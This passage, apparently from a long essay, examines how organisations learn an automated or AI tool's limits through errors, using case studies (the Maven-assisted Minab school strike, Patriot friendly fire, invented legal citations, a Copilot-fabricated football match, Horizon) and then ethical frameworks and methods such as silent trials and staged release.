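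US Central Command ran the campaign and planned it with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources for commanders. The school was entered into Maven with its outdated label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but Maven did much of that work in minutes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the system to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

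Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence but could not explain why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract specifies.

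A mistaken belief of this kind changes how people interpret a screen with no warning on it. Suppose 5% of targets rest on outdated information, and a planner believes that the software flags 80% of those. When a target has no flag, the planner will think there is about a 1% chance that its information is outdated. If the software does not look for the problem, the chance is still 5%. The planner could notice the mistake by looking at the whole list, because a working check should flag about 40 targets in 1,000, and a list with no such flags would suggest that the software was not checking.

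Several people had a chance to correct the label. An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database, Bloomberg reported in June (*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Commanders can also order "target vetting", a review of the intelligence behind each target, but military doctrine makes this optional. Central Command vetted targets before the war, yet the school stayed on the list.

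The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person about 62 working days and ten people just over six. The cut could have made a full review impractical even if commanders had asked for one.

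People inside the military learned of the error much sooner than the public did. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. A source told CNN that officials understood within days how the mistake had happened, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Reuters reported on 5 March that a preliminary review pointed to US forces, according to Stewart and Ali's (2026) *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October, Pentagon officials were planning to hold the full report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

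A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime and that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources instead emphasise the old label. Both accounts may be true, but a better database would fix only the label. A report of a commander's whereabouts needs checking on the day of the strike.

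Most of the dead were children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties in war, has identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The prosecutor of Minab County gave a final toll of 156, down from an earlier 168. American newspapers reported at least 175 in March and nearly 200 in June. The early figures were uncertain partly because about 40% of the bodies were at first too badly damaged to identify, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman.

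After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. The software now does roughly what some users had wrongly assumed it already did. Users will still need to know what share of outdated entries the function catches, because a check that catches half of them could inspire as much confidence as one that catches nearly all.

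Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who compiled the target lists rather than AI. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. Bloomberg's later account deserves more weight on what Central Command's staff believed, because its sources had taken part in the inquiry, whereas these officials spoke less than three weeks after the strike.

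The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. People had entered the wrong label and failed to correct it, and a planner without Maven would have seen the same label. Maven sped up the work, which left less time for doubt, and some staff assumed it was checking the data. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led the military's Maven programme, holds the command responsible for verifying intelligence and sees no excuse for failing to do so, The Decoder reports.

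### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American system of radars and launchers that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

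The crews believed that the classifications were good enough to act on within seconds. A British board of inquiry, reporting on the Tornado in 2004, found that the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and covered little about spotting false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly described the wider force's procedures as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks.

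The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot. If the software had mislabelled one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have given about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The real share depends on how many flights passed within range of a battery. But a crew trained on simulated missile attacks had reason to trust a warning much less over Kuwait than in training, just as the ward nurse did with an infection alarm tested in intensive care.

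The main safeguard was an electronic exchange in which an aircraft identifies itself as friendly. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the identification modes. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they could not easily consult anyone with more information because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived.

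John Hawley, an army psychologist who spent decades working on Patriot, has written that tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft before the loss of an aircraft made the error obvious. The army had not changed its training or procedures in response to those tests. The consequences fell on aircrews who had no part in choosing or operating the system.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how crews put their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, so that nothing could fire without a further step. This did not prevent the second shooting ten days later, when a battery's crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, still set to engage automatically, fired. The crew had added a safeguard without fully understanding how it worked with the automatic mode.

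The Defense Science Board later called for better identification, shared information between batteries and more human control. In the 2017 report *Patriot Wars*, Hawley still worried that the army relied on routine drills that did not give crews enough expertise to question the system. The New Republic (2026) writes that, early in the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command reported that friendly fire had brought down three American F-15E fighters. This shows that forces still struggle to recognise their own aircraft, but not that anyone forgot the Patriot lesson, since friendly fire can have causes unrelated to software.

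### Court filings that cite invented cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The fake decisions had plausible names, case numbers and quotations.

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, thought ChatGPT was something like a search engine and did not realise it could make up a case. He asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. This gave him no independent evidence, because the same system had produced the case.

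A proper check would have taken a few minutes in a legal database. A nurse who stops verifying a reliable monitor may be using limited time well, but that excuse hardly applies to six citations in a signed court document. Courts have another safeguard in the opposing side, which has a strong incentive to look for mistakes. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge.

The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also said that false citations waste the opponent's money and the court's time, and can deprive a client of arguments based on real precedents. He dismissed the claim separately because it was filed too late, so the invented cases probably did not decide the outcome.

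The fine made news around the world, but lawyers continued to file invented material. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which courts found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It listed about 120 decisions in May 2025 and more than 500 by November. Many involve people representing themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata*.

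Judges have responded with heavier penalties. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar. She doubted that fines and embarrassment were enough, given the number of earlier cases. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written the drafts himself and then used ChatGPT to improve them, not expecting it to insert quotations.

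Most of those false quotations were attributed to real cases. A lawyer who had learned from *Mata* to check that a case exists would have missed them. Specialist legal tools make similar errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested products from two major legal publishers and found that they gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. An answer that links to a genuine decision can still misstate what the court decided, so checking it means reading the decision.

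Lawyers sometimes sign documents without knowing that AI was involved. In an English case from 2025, a solicitor relied on his client's research, unaware that the client had used AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council-led body, about a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group decided to bar the visiting fans. The police evidence referred to a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had produced the false result.

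The force's leaders did not believe they were relying on AI, so they could not adjust how much they trusted it. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the false match came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, writing that he had since learned the error came from Copilot.

Before submitting the evidence, the police should have looked up West Ham's results, which showed that the club had played Olympiacos that night. The advisory group was also meant to examine the evidence, but its members depended on the police for intelligence and had little reason to doubt a fixture list. The error came out only after the decision, when politicians and journalists examined the grounds for the ban.

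The ban immediately harmed Maccabi's supporters by treating them as a danger, partly on false evidence. The club later said it would decline any tickets it was offered, so the ban's practical effect is hard to measure. The affair also damaged many Jewish people's trust in the police.

The advice would have been unsound even without Copilot. In a review for the home secretary, Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a decision it already favoured. The invented match helped the case for a ban, which may be why nobody checked it. Guildford retired within days of the review, and the home secretary announced plans to restore her office's power to dismiss chief constables. That power would make police leaders easier to hold to account, but it wouldn't help officers check a chatbot's answers.

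### Horizon and the Post Office

Organisations trusted computers too much long before chatbots existed. In 1999, the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu that contained no AI. Faults in Horizon sometimes made money appear to be missing from a branch when it was not.

The Post Office trusted the figures even though the branch operators, known as sub-postmasters, doubted them. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She eventually pleaded guilty to false accounting. More training for operators would not have solved this problem, because they were already sceptical but had no power to act on their doubts.

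The operators could call the helpline or dispute a shortfall, but many later testified that staff told them nobody else had reported such problems. The Post Office interpreted their contracts as requiring them to repay the missing money. If they went to trial, the court presumed that the computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

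The Post Office defended Horizon as robust, but even a system that was reliable overall could produce false shortfalls at individual branches. If software corrupted the accounts of one branch in 1,000 each month, a network of 12,000 branches would have 144 false monthly accounts a year, even though 99.9% were correct. Before the Post Office could treat a shortfall as evidence of theft, it needed to know how common such faults were compared with theft.

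Operators, campaigners and a few journalists collected the complaints that the Post Office had handled one by one. In 2019, after 555 operators sued, the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that its defects could cause false shortfalls. The first branches had begun using it about two decades earlier.

Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to the Post Office's Horizon system. Others lost their businesses or homes without facing trial. Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. He also concluded that the Post Office kept insisting Horizon was accurate when some of its senior staff knew, or should have known, that it could make errors.

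Parliament quashed most of the convictions in a single act in 2024, and the government has paid more than £1 billion in compensation. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption about computer evidence, after operators had lived with its consequences for a quarter of a century.

### Which lessons lasted?

In all five cases, somebody knew about the limit before the harm occurred. Palantir knew what Maven was supposed to check, and an analyst had noticed the changes at the school. Testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft, and Fujitsu engineers knew of faults in Horizon. OpenAI and Microsoft warn users that their chatbots can make mistakes. The harm occurred because this knowledge had not reached the people who needed it, or because those people had ignored it.

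The Horizon scandal led to the largest legal remedy, but mostly for past victims. The Post Office would now find it hard to prosecute an operator on Horizon data alone, and that will probably remain true. Whether British courts will be more sceptical of another organisation's software depends on the rules of evidence, and perhaps on whether the judge remembers Horizon.

The lesson of *Mata* has been short-lived for a different reason. Every lawyer and self-represented litigant has to learn it separately, and the errors have changed from invented cases to invented quotations from real cases. A lawyer who pays a heavier fine learns from it, but the fine may do little for someone who thinks they are only using a tool to tidy their prose.

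The lesson from Patriot was more likely to last because a military can change equipment and procedures for every crew. But the standby setting shows that a quick change can fail if people don't understand the system it is meant to control. Hawley's later criticism suggests that equipment was easier to change than training.

It is too early to judge Minab and West Midlands. Maven's new function could outlast anyone's memory of the strike, an advantage over telling planners to be careful. But secrecy limits who can learn from the strike. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and its officers also need to know which checks American planners wrongly assumed the software was making. Britain published its report on the Tornado 14 months after the aircraft was shot down, while the Pentagon has been reviewing Central Command's investigation into Minab since April.

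### What accident reports cannot show

Investigations usually begin after harm has been done. If Maven had recommended a different outdated site and the missiles had hit an empty warehouse, there would probably have been no inquiry, even though the planners would have made the same mistake. Reports therefore contain few cases in which a tool was wrong and luck prevented the damage, and even fewer in which someone noticed the error in time. Someone who reads only accident reports can learn how checks fail but can't tell how often they work.

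A count of accidents also has to be compared with the number of occasions on which an accident could have happened. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or one in 20,500. But Hawley counted only 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. The first rate is relevant to a pilot judging how dangerous it is to fly, although it includes many flights that never came near a battery, and the second to a crew about to fire. Neither would be enough to compare Patriot with a system that left more decisions to people.

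Nobody can calculate an error rate from Charlotin's database, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. If ten times as many people used AI and their rate of false citations fell by half, the number of bad filings would still rise fivefold. The count would also rise if judges became better at spotting them. The growth from 120 decisions to more than 500 shows that the problem persists, but not that the average user has become more careless.

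To decide whether a tool made things worse, investigators would also have to know what people would have done without it. US forces hit wrong targets before Maven became central to their planning. In August 2021, for example, they misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. One strike from each period cannot show whether errors have become more or less frequent. To find out, the military would have to compare the share of strikes that hit wrong targets in each period, allowing for differences in the targets and the pace of the war.

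Hindsight bias is harder to correct with better records. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events and judge how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than those who had not, and were largely unaware that this knowledge had influenced them.

The same effect makes it hard to judge the people who reviewed Minab. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings, and anyone who knows that children died there will see a school. An analyst with hundreds of other images to review may have seen a compound with some recent building work. That doesn't excuse a failure to look, but it means we can't assume that every reviewer would have noticed the school.

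The Pentagon could get a better estimate by giving the original file to analysts who have not heard of Minab, mixed in with several hundred ordinary targets and with the same time limit. If nine in ten flagged it, the original reviewers were probably careless. If only one in ten did, replacing those reviewers would do little to protect the next school.

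## Is it acceptable to let people learn a tool's limits by making errors?

An organisation that adopts an AI tool will learn some of the tool's limits from errors, whether or not it plans to. But it can influence where those errors happen and how much damage they do before somebody stops them. Whether it is acceptable to let staff learn this way depends partly on how well people learn from errors and who gets hurt in the meantime.

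### The case for trial and error

The best-known defence of letting people learn from errors is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It contrasts anticipation, which means predicting harm and preventing it, with resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover and do better next time. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because people cannot predict most dangers and waste effort preparing for the wrong ones. He compared it to regular jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during each run but lowers the risk overall.

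Avoiding one risk can also create a bigger one. Contemporary Thinkers, a website that summarises his work, gives his example of a ban on a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, which may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. Similarly, if a hospital bans a diagnostic tool because of its known errors, some doctors might turn to chatbots on their phones, and nobody would record the chatbots' errors.

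Some limits appear only in real use. When Google tried out an AI system for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics, nurses often had to take photographs in poorly lit rooms. The system rejected about a fifth of the first 1,800 or so images as too poor to grade, and patients could be sent to a specialist elsewhere even if their eyes were healthy. The system had performed very well on good images, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the problem. Google's researchers did not need a wrong diagnosis to find it, because they were watching the clinics at work and everyone in the room could see when an image was rejected.

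Delaying adoption can also harm people. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. If a programme screening 500,000 women a year achieved the same gain, a six-month delay would mean about 350 fewer cancers found at screening. Some of those women would find their cancer later without much harm, and some of the cancers would never have caused any. The other women would be worse off because of the delay, but nobody would trace the harm back to it.

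### Errors as experiments

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents, saw human error as an unsuccessful experiment in an unforgiving environment. People learning a skill try to work faster or with less effort, and they find the limits by sometimes exceeding them. A typist who never makes an error is probably typing too slowly. Her environment is forgiving because she can see a wrong letter and delete it. When an operator in a chemical plant experiments in the same way and opens the wrong valve, investigators call it human error.

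On this view, managers should make errors visible and reversible instead of trying to eliminate them. *The ironies of human factors* (Dekker, 2025) makes the related argument that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to control with training, procedures and automation, even though few of those solutions would work if people did not adapt them. Experimenting with an infection alarm, for example, may teach a nurse which patients trigger false alarms, something the nurse might not learn by only following the instructions.

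The evidence is mixed on the intuitive idea that people remember their own errors best. Keith and Frese's 2008 meta-analysis of 24 studies found that training that encouraged people to make errors and learn from them led to performance 0.44 standard deviations better than other training did. The trainees were often learning software, where an error wastes a few minutes.

KC, Staats and Gino (2013) analysed more than 6,500 operations in which 71 heart surgeons used a new technology. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but more after their colleagues' failures than after their colleagues' successes. The researchers' explanation is that people blame their own failures on circumstances and so don't look for a lesson in them. If that holds for AI tools, a doctor may learn more from hearing about a colleague's error than from making it herself. An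 organisation would then get much of the benefit from one error if it told everyone about it.

### When the first error is the last trial

Wildavsky's argument assumes that people survive their errors and can try again. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) studied organisations for which this is often untrue, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. An air traffic control centre can't find the minimum safe distance between airliners by letting them fly closer together until two collide. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, a retrospective on this research, trial-and-error learning was a basic assumption at the time, so researchers wanted to explain groups in which "the first error was the last trial". These high-reliability organisations learn from small mistakes and near misses, but they can't rely on learning from disasters.

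Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so the disagreement is about how often this exception applies. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". AEI (2024), an American think tank, used his argument against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. It doubted that a government committee could choose the right safety measures in advance. But the bill mainly concerned catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks, where trial and error is hardest to defend.

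Most AI errors in hospitals and courts are not catastrophes on that scale. The organisation survives them and can try again, even if a patient dies. A different objection applies to these errors, which is that they seldom harm the person who learns from them. Rasmussen's typist corrects her own letter, and Wildavsky's jogger accepts a risk for the sake of his own heart. But by the time a judge learns that a risk score is unreliable for teenagers, a teenager has already spent months in custody and gains nothing from the lesson.

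### Surgeons and their first patients

Doctors have argued about this for decades, because every surgeon has a first patient. In 1995 Moore and Bennett reported on 55 surgeons who were learning to remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery. They estimated that the risk of injuring the bile duct was 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth.

Harder operations take longer to learn. Vickers and colleagues (2007) followed nearly 8,000 men who had their prostates removed to treat cancer. The chance that the cancer would return within five years was 17.9% if the surgeon had done ten such operations before, and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250. If this gap of 7.2 percentage points closes steadily over the 240 operations in between, the average excess risk is 3.6 points, and about nine of those 240 patients will have a recurrence they would have avoided with a surgeon who had already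 done 250.

Future patients gain from this, since without new surgeons nobody could have the operation. They can also gain when experienced surgeons change their methods. Bull and colleagues (2000) studied a London children's hospital whose surgeons adopted a new operation for babies born with their main arteries transposed. Early deaths rose during the changeover, but children treated later had better long-term prospects than the old operation offered. It is hard to argue that the surgeons should have kept to the old operation, or to tell the parents of the first babies that the trade-off was fair.

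The surgical profession has three main answers to the problem of surgeons learning on patients: supervision, disclosure and simulation. Under supervision, a senior surgeon takes over before a mistake injures the patient. Disclosure means telling patients how experienced their surgeon is. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a jury could hear evidence about a surgeon's limited experience when deciding whether his patient had given informed consent. Simulation lets surgeons make their first attempts without a patient.

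Disclosure creates a problem because patients who can choose will avoid beginners. The surgeon Atul Gawande admitted in *The Learning Curve* (2002) that he had picked a senior cardiologist over a trainee for his son. If well-informed families do this, trainees will practise on the children of less informed families. Gawande suggested that it may be better for nobody to have this choice unless everyone can.

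Simulation and disclosure carry over to AI tools to some extent. Supervision is harder to carry over because it depends on someone who has already learned. A senior surgeon has done the operation hundreds of times, but when a department installs a new tool, the consultant may know its limits no better than the trainee does, though she can still catch errors in the diagnosis itself. Surgeons also get better by operating, but a department that doesn't notice the tool's errors may use it on 250 patients and be no better at judging its output than on the first day.

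### Which failures are worth having?

*Strategies for Learning from Failure* (Edmondson, 2011) sorts organisational failures into three classes. Preventable failures happen in routine work when someone departs from a known procedure because of inattention, lack of ability or deliberate choice. Complex failures happen when needs, people and problems combine in a way they never have before. In these, several small failures go unnoticed and line up, which is how Edmondson says most hospital accidents happen. Intelligent failures come from well-designed experiments in unfamiliar territory, where nobody could have known the answer in advance. In a later book, according to IMD's *Right kind of wrong*, she calls preventable failures "basic".

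The invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* were a preventable failure. Although ChatGPT was new, lawyers already knew to check citations, and the lawyer could have experimented safely by asking it about cases he knew. The strike on the school in Minab looks like a complex failure, because several reviews missed the same outdated label. An intelligent failure would be a hospital trying a tool on 50 old scans and finding that the tool can't read images from one make of scanner.

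Edmondson warns managers against running experiments that are larger than necessary. When the design firm IDEO started a new strategy service, it tried the service on one small project for a mattress company and did not announce it publicly. The project failed, but IDEO learned from it, and the service later brought in more than a third of the firm's revenue. A hospital group that installs a tool in 20 hospitals on the same day may learn little more than it would from one hospital, and may do 20 times the damage.

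Edmondson's classification of failures leaves out who bears the harm. IDEO's client lost some time and money on advice it did not use. A hospital might run an equally well-designed experiment and injure a patient who never knew about it, and the failure would still be intelligent by her definition. Managers are also tempted to use the label because it is more flattering to say they were experimenting than to admit they didn't check.

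### Conditions for a responsible experiment

van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, puts the people who bear the risk at the centre. He calls a technology experimental if there is so little experience of using it that nobody can judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Introducing it is then an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but a language model in a police control room probably is.

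The philosopher van de Poel also explains why waiting for certainty doesn't work, drawing on the control dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually and watching what happens, under 16 conditions that he derives from four principles of medical ethics.

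| Principle | Conditions, in short |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | No other reasonable way to learn the risks; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to change or stop; contained risks; deliberate, gradual scaling up; flexibility, without lock-in; no loss of society's ability to recover |
| Do good | Reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
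| Respect autonomy | People affected are informed, can influence the experiment and can withdraw; a democratically legitimate body approves it |
| Be just | Vulnerable people are left out, protected or benefit especially; risks and benefits are fairly shared; harm is reversible or compensated |

The table leaves out individual informed consent, although it is central to medical research. Van de Poel excludes it because an organisation may not be able to identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if it could, asking each of them would give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to others. Informed consent also requires information about risks, and that information may not exist yet. He replaces individual consent with collective approval, and adds the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it so that a majority can't simply sacrifice a few people.

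High-stakes organisations will find some of these conditions hard to meet. A defendant can't withdraw from a court that uses risk scores, and civilians near a target can't influence the software that helped select it. Post Office branch operators could leave Horizon only by giving up their branches. Van de Poel doesn't intend the conditions as a checklist, and allows stronger moral reasons to override any of them. This makes the framework usable, but easy for a determined organisation to get around. For example, an army could claim that the urgency of war overrides nearly every condition in the table.

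### A test with five parts

Van de Poel's first condition comes before the others. An organisation has no good excuse for discovering a limit during a patient's care if it could have found that limit in a simulation or a silent trial, in which staff record the tool's outputs but don't use them. For limits that these tests can't reveal, five questions follow from the arguments so far.

1. *Is the error reversible?* A clerk can correct a wrong address, but nobody can give back a year in prison. Compensation helps without undoing the harm.
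2. *Will somebody notice it, and how soon?* An unnoticed error does the same damage and teaches nothing.
3. *Who bears it, and did they agree?* A programmer who loses an afternoon to bad code chose the tool. A patient usually did not, and may not know that it exists.
4. *Is the damage bounded?* A cap on the number of cases, the size of a payment or the length of a trial limits the harm even if everything else goes wrong.
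5. *Will the lesson reach others?* If it stays with one person, everyone else has to make the same error.

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, since they don't carry equal weight. Surgery is often irreversible, but patients accept it because they agree to the operation, one operation affects one person, and a supervisor is watching. Nothing compensates in this way for a "no" to the second question, because the defence of learning by error is that people learn from their errors, and an organisation can't learn from errors it never notices.

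The fifth question depends heavily on how managers react to errors. Edmondson asked executives what share of the failures in their organisations deserved blame, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked how many were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. These figures are executives' impressions, but if they are roughly right, many people have good reason to keep what they learn from errors to themselves.

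### How many errors does one lesson take?

Suppose staff notice each of a tool's errors with probability *q*, independently of the others. On average, the tool makes 1/*q* errors up to and including the first one they notice. If they notice one in three, they miss an average of two errors before noticing the first.

That is only an average. The chance that staff notice none of the first three errors is (2/3)³, or about 30%, and eight errors must occur before there is a 95% chance that they have noticed at least one. A single error also seldom reveals a pattern. If staff need to notice three errors on children's scans before they suspect that the tool has a problem with those scans, it will have made nine such errors on average.

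The delay before an error comes to light can matter more than the chance of noticing it. If the tool makes *r* errors a month and a noticed error takes *L* months to surface, the average number of errors before anyone can react is

$$E = \frac{1}{q} + rL.$$

The second term counts the errors the tool makes between the first noticeable error and its discovery.

Sharing lessons reduces the total number of errors. If 20 hospitals use the same tool and each must notice an error for itself, 60 errors will occur on average, even with no delay. If the first hospital to notice tells the rest at once and they act on the warning, the average is three across all 20. The warning needs enough detail for the others to recognise the same kind of case.

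### A draft memo and a cancer screen

People could eventually notice one error in three in each of two uses of AI. In the first, a civil servant asks a chatbot to draft an internal memo about bus fares, and a colleague checks the figures before the memo goes any further. In the second, software clears the mammograms it classifies as normal, and no radiologist looks at them.

| | Reviewed draft memo | Unreviewed cancer screen |
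|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Yes, until someone acts on it | No, because a cancer may grow in the meantime |
| Noticed? | One error in three, within a day | One error in three, after about 18 months |
| Who bears it? | Mostly the writer, who chose the tool | Women who did not choose it and may not know about it |
| Bounded? | By the length and use of one memo | Only by the size of the programme |
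| Lesson shared? | Easily, if the writer tells the team | Only if someone links later cancers to the old scans |

Suppose the memos and the screen each produce five errors a month, where a screening error is a cancer that the software misses and a radiologist would have found. The delay adds almost nothing for the memos, so the office learns something after about three errors. With the screen's 18-month delay, 93 women (3 + 5 × 18) have a missed cancer before the hospital can connect the first one to the software.

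The memo passes the test easily while it remains an internal draft. The police evidence about a football match that never took place also began as ordinary office work. Once it reached the group deciding on the ban, the visiting fans bore the consequences of the error, though they had not chosen the tool and could not check its output. An organisation therefore has to apply the test to how people use a document, and apply it again when that use changes.

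The screen fails all five parts as described, but the hospital need not give up the software. Suppose a radiologist rereads a random tenth of the cleared scans within a week. Each missed cancer now has a one in ten chance of being in the sample, compared with one in three before, but the wait falls from 18 months to a week. About 11 cancers therefore go undetected before the first discovery (10 + 5 × ¼, rounded) instead of 93. By then the software has been making these errors for only about two months, so more of them can still be reversed if the hospital rereads the other scans and calls the women back.

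Even if the hospital rereads a tenth of the scans, the women may not have agreed to the arrangement. The hospital could tell them beforehand that software alone may clear their scans, and let them ask for a radiologist. Those who ask would probably be better informed than average, like the families who avoid trainee surgeons, so the hospital would still owe the others good reason to expect the software to be safe.

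### Replies from both sides

Defenders of trial and error can object that the test favours whatever an organisation already does. Radiologists also miss cancers, and those errors surface just as late. Women don't choose who reads their scans, and the radiologist may never hear what happened. If the software misses 60 cancers a year that radiologists would find, but finds 100 that they would miss, keeping it out means 40 more missed cancers a year, among women who didn't agree to the delay either.

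This objection works against anyone who applies the test only to new tools, but the hospital has to know both numbers before it can use the argument. A trial such as MASAI can supply much of that information, and the radiologists in it still read the scans. Staff can't get it from scattered errors, because they see only some of the 60 cancers that the software missed and don't know which of the 100 it found would otherwise have been missed. Once a hospital has good evidence that a tool does better overall, its remaining errors are like the complications of a useful drug. Until then, patients are bearing the harm from those errors so that the hospital can learn.

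Opponents have a stronger reply, which is that the supposed lessons were often already available. This was true of Patriot and Horizon, where people died or went to prison. An organisation that says it is learning by trial and error should be able to name the limits it could not have found in a less harmful way, and the person who will stop the tool when one appears.

Wildavsky could accept nearly all of this and still point out, correctly, that even the most careful testing will miss some of a tool's limits. A rule against ever learning from errors would therefore be impossible to follow. But his argument supports small experiments whose results people notice and pass on, not putting an untested tool into every hospital or command post and waiting for complaints.

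## Can users learn a tool's limits before anyone is harmed?

Users can learn about many of a tool's errors without anyone being harmed, as long as somebody finds examples of those errors first. A hospital can look for them by running the tool on live patients without acting on its outputs. It can then use what it finds to train staff, test them during ordinary work, or tell them what to look out for. Other methods change what users see or do when they make a decision, for example by adding explanations or making users answer before they see the tool's advice. A good method helps people reject wrong outputs and still accept correct ones, but some methods only make people trust all outputs more, or all outputs less.

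### Silent trials and staged release

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which are obstructed. The trial was silent, meaning that doctors did not act on the predictions. Kwong and colleagues (2022) reported that on past records, the model scored a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one 90% of the time. On new patients this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the figure was 85% to 91% in two further groups of patients.

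A silent trial can also give cleaner data than ordinary use. If doctors treat a patient because of an infection alarm, the patient may never develop the infection, and a correct alarm then looks false. In a silent trial, doctors don't see the alarm, so it can't affect treatment, and staff can later compare it with what happened.

A trial in which nobody sees the tool's outputs can't show how staff will respond to them. It also creates an ethical problem when the tool marks a cancer that the radiologist missed. The hospital can have someone compare the output with her report after she has signed it, and call the patient back if needed. This makes the trial data less clean, but otherwise the cancer would go untreated.

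A staged release starts with a few users or cases and adds more as results come in. Small stages can miss rare errors. If a tool makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases, a first stage of 300 cases has a 26% chance of containing one, and a stage of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The larger stage would contain three such errors on average, and they would affect real patients. A silent trial of 3,000 cases would be just as likely to contain the error and would harm nobody, so it should come first. Staged release is better used to find problems that depend on how people use the tool. In the five-part test for learning by error, staged release helps mainly by limiting the damage.

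### Training in which the tool errs

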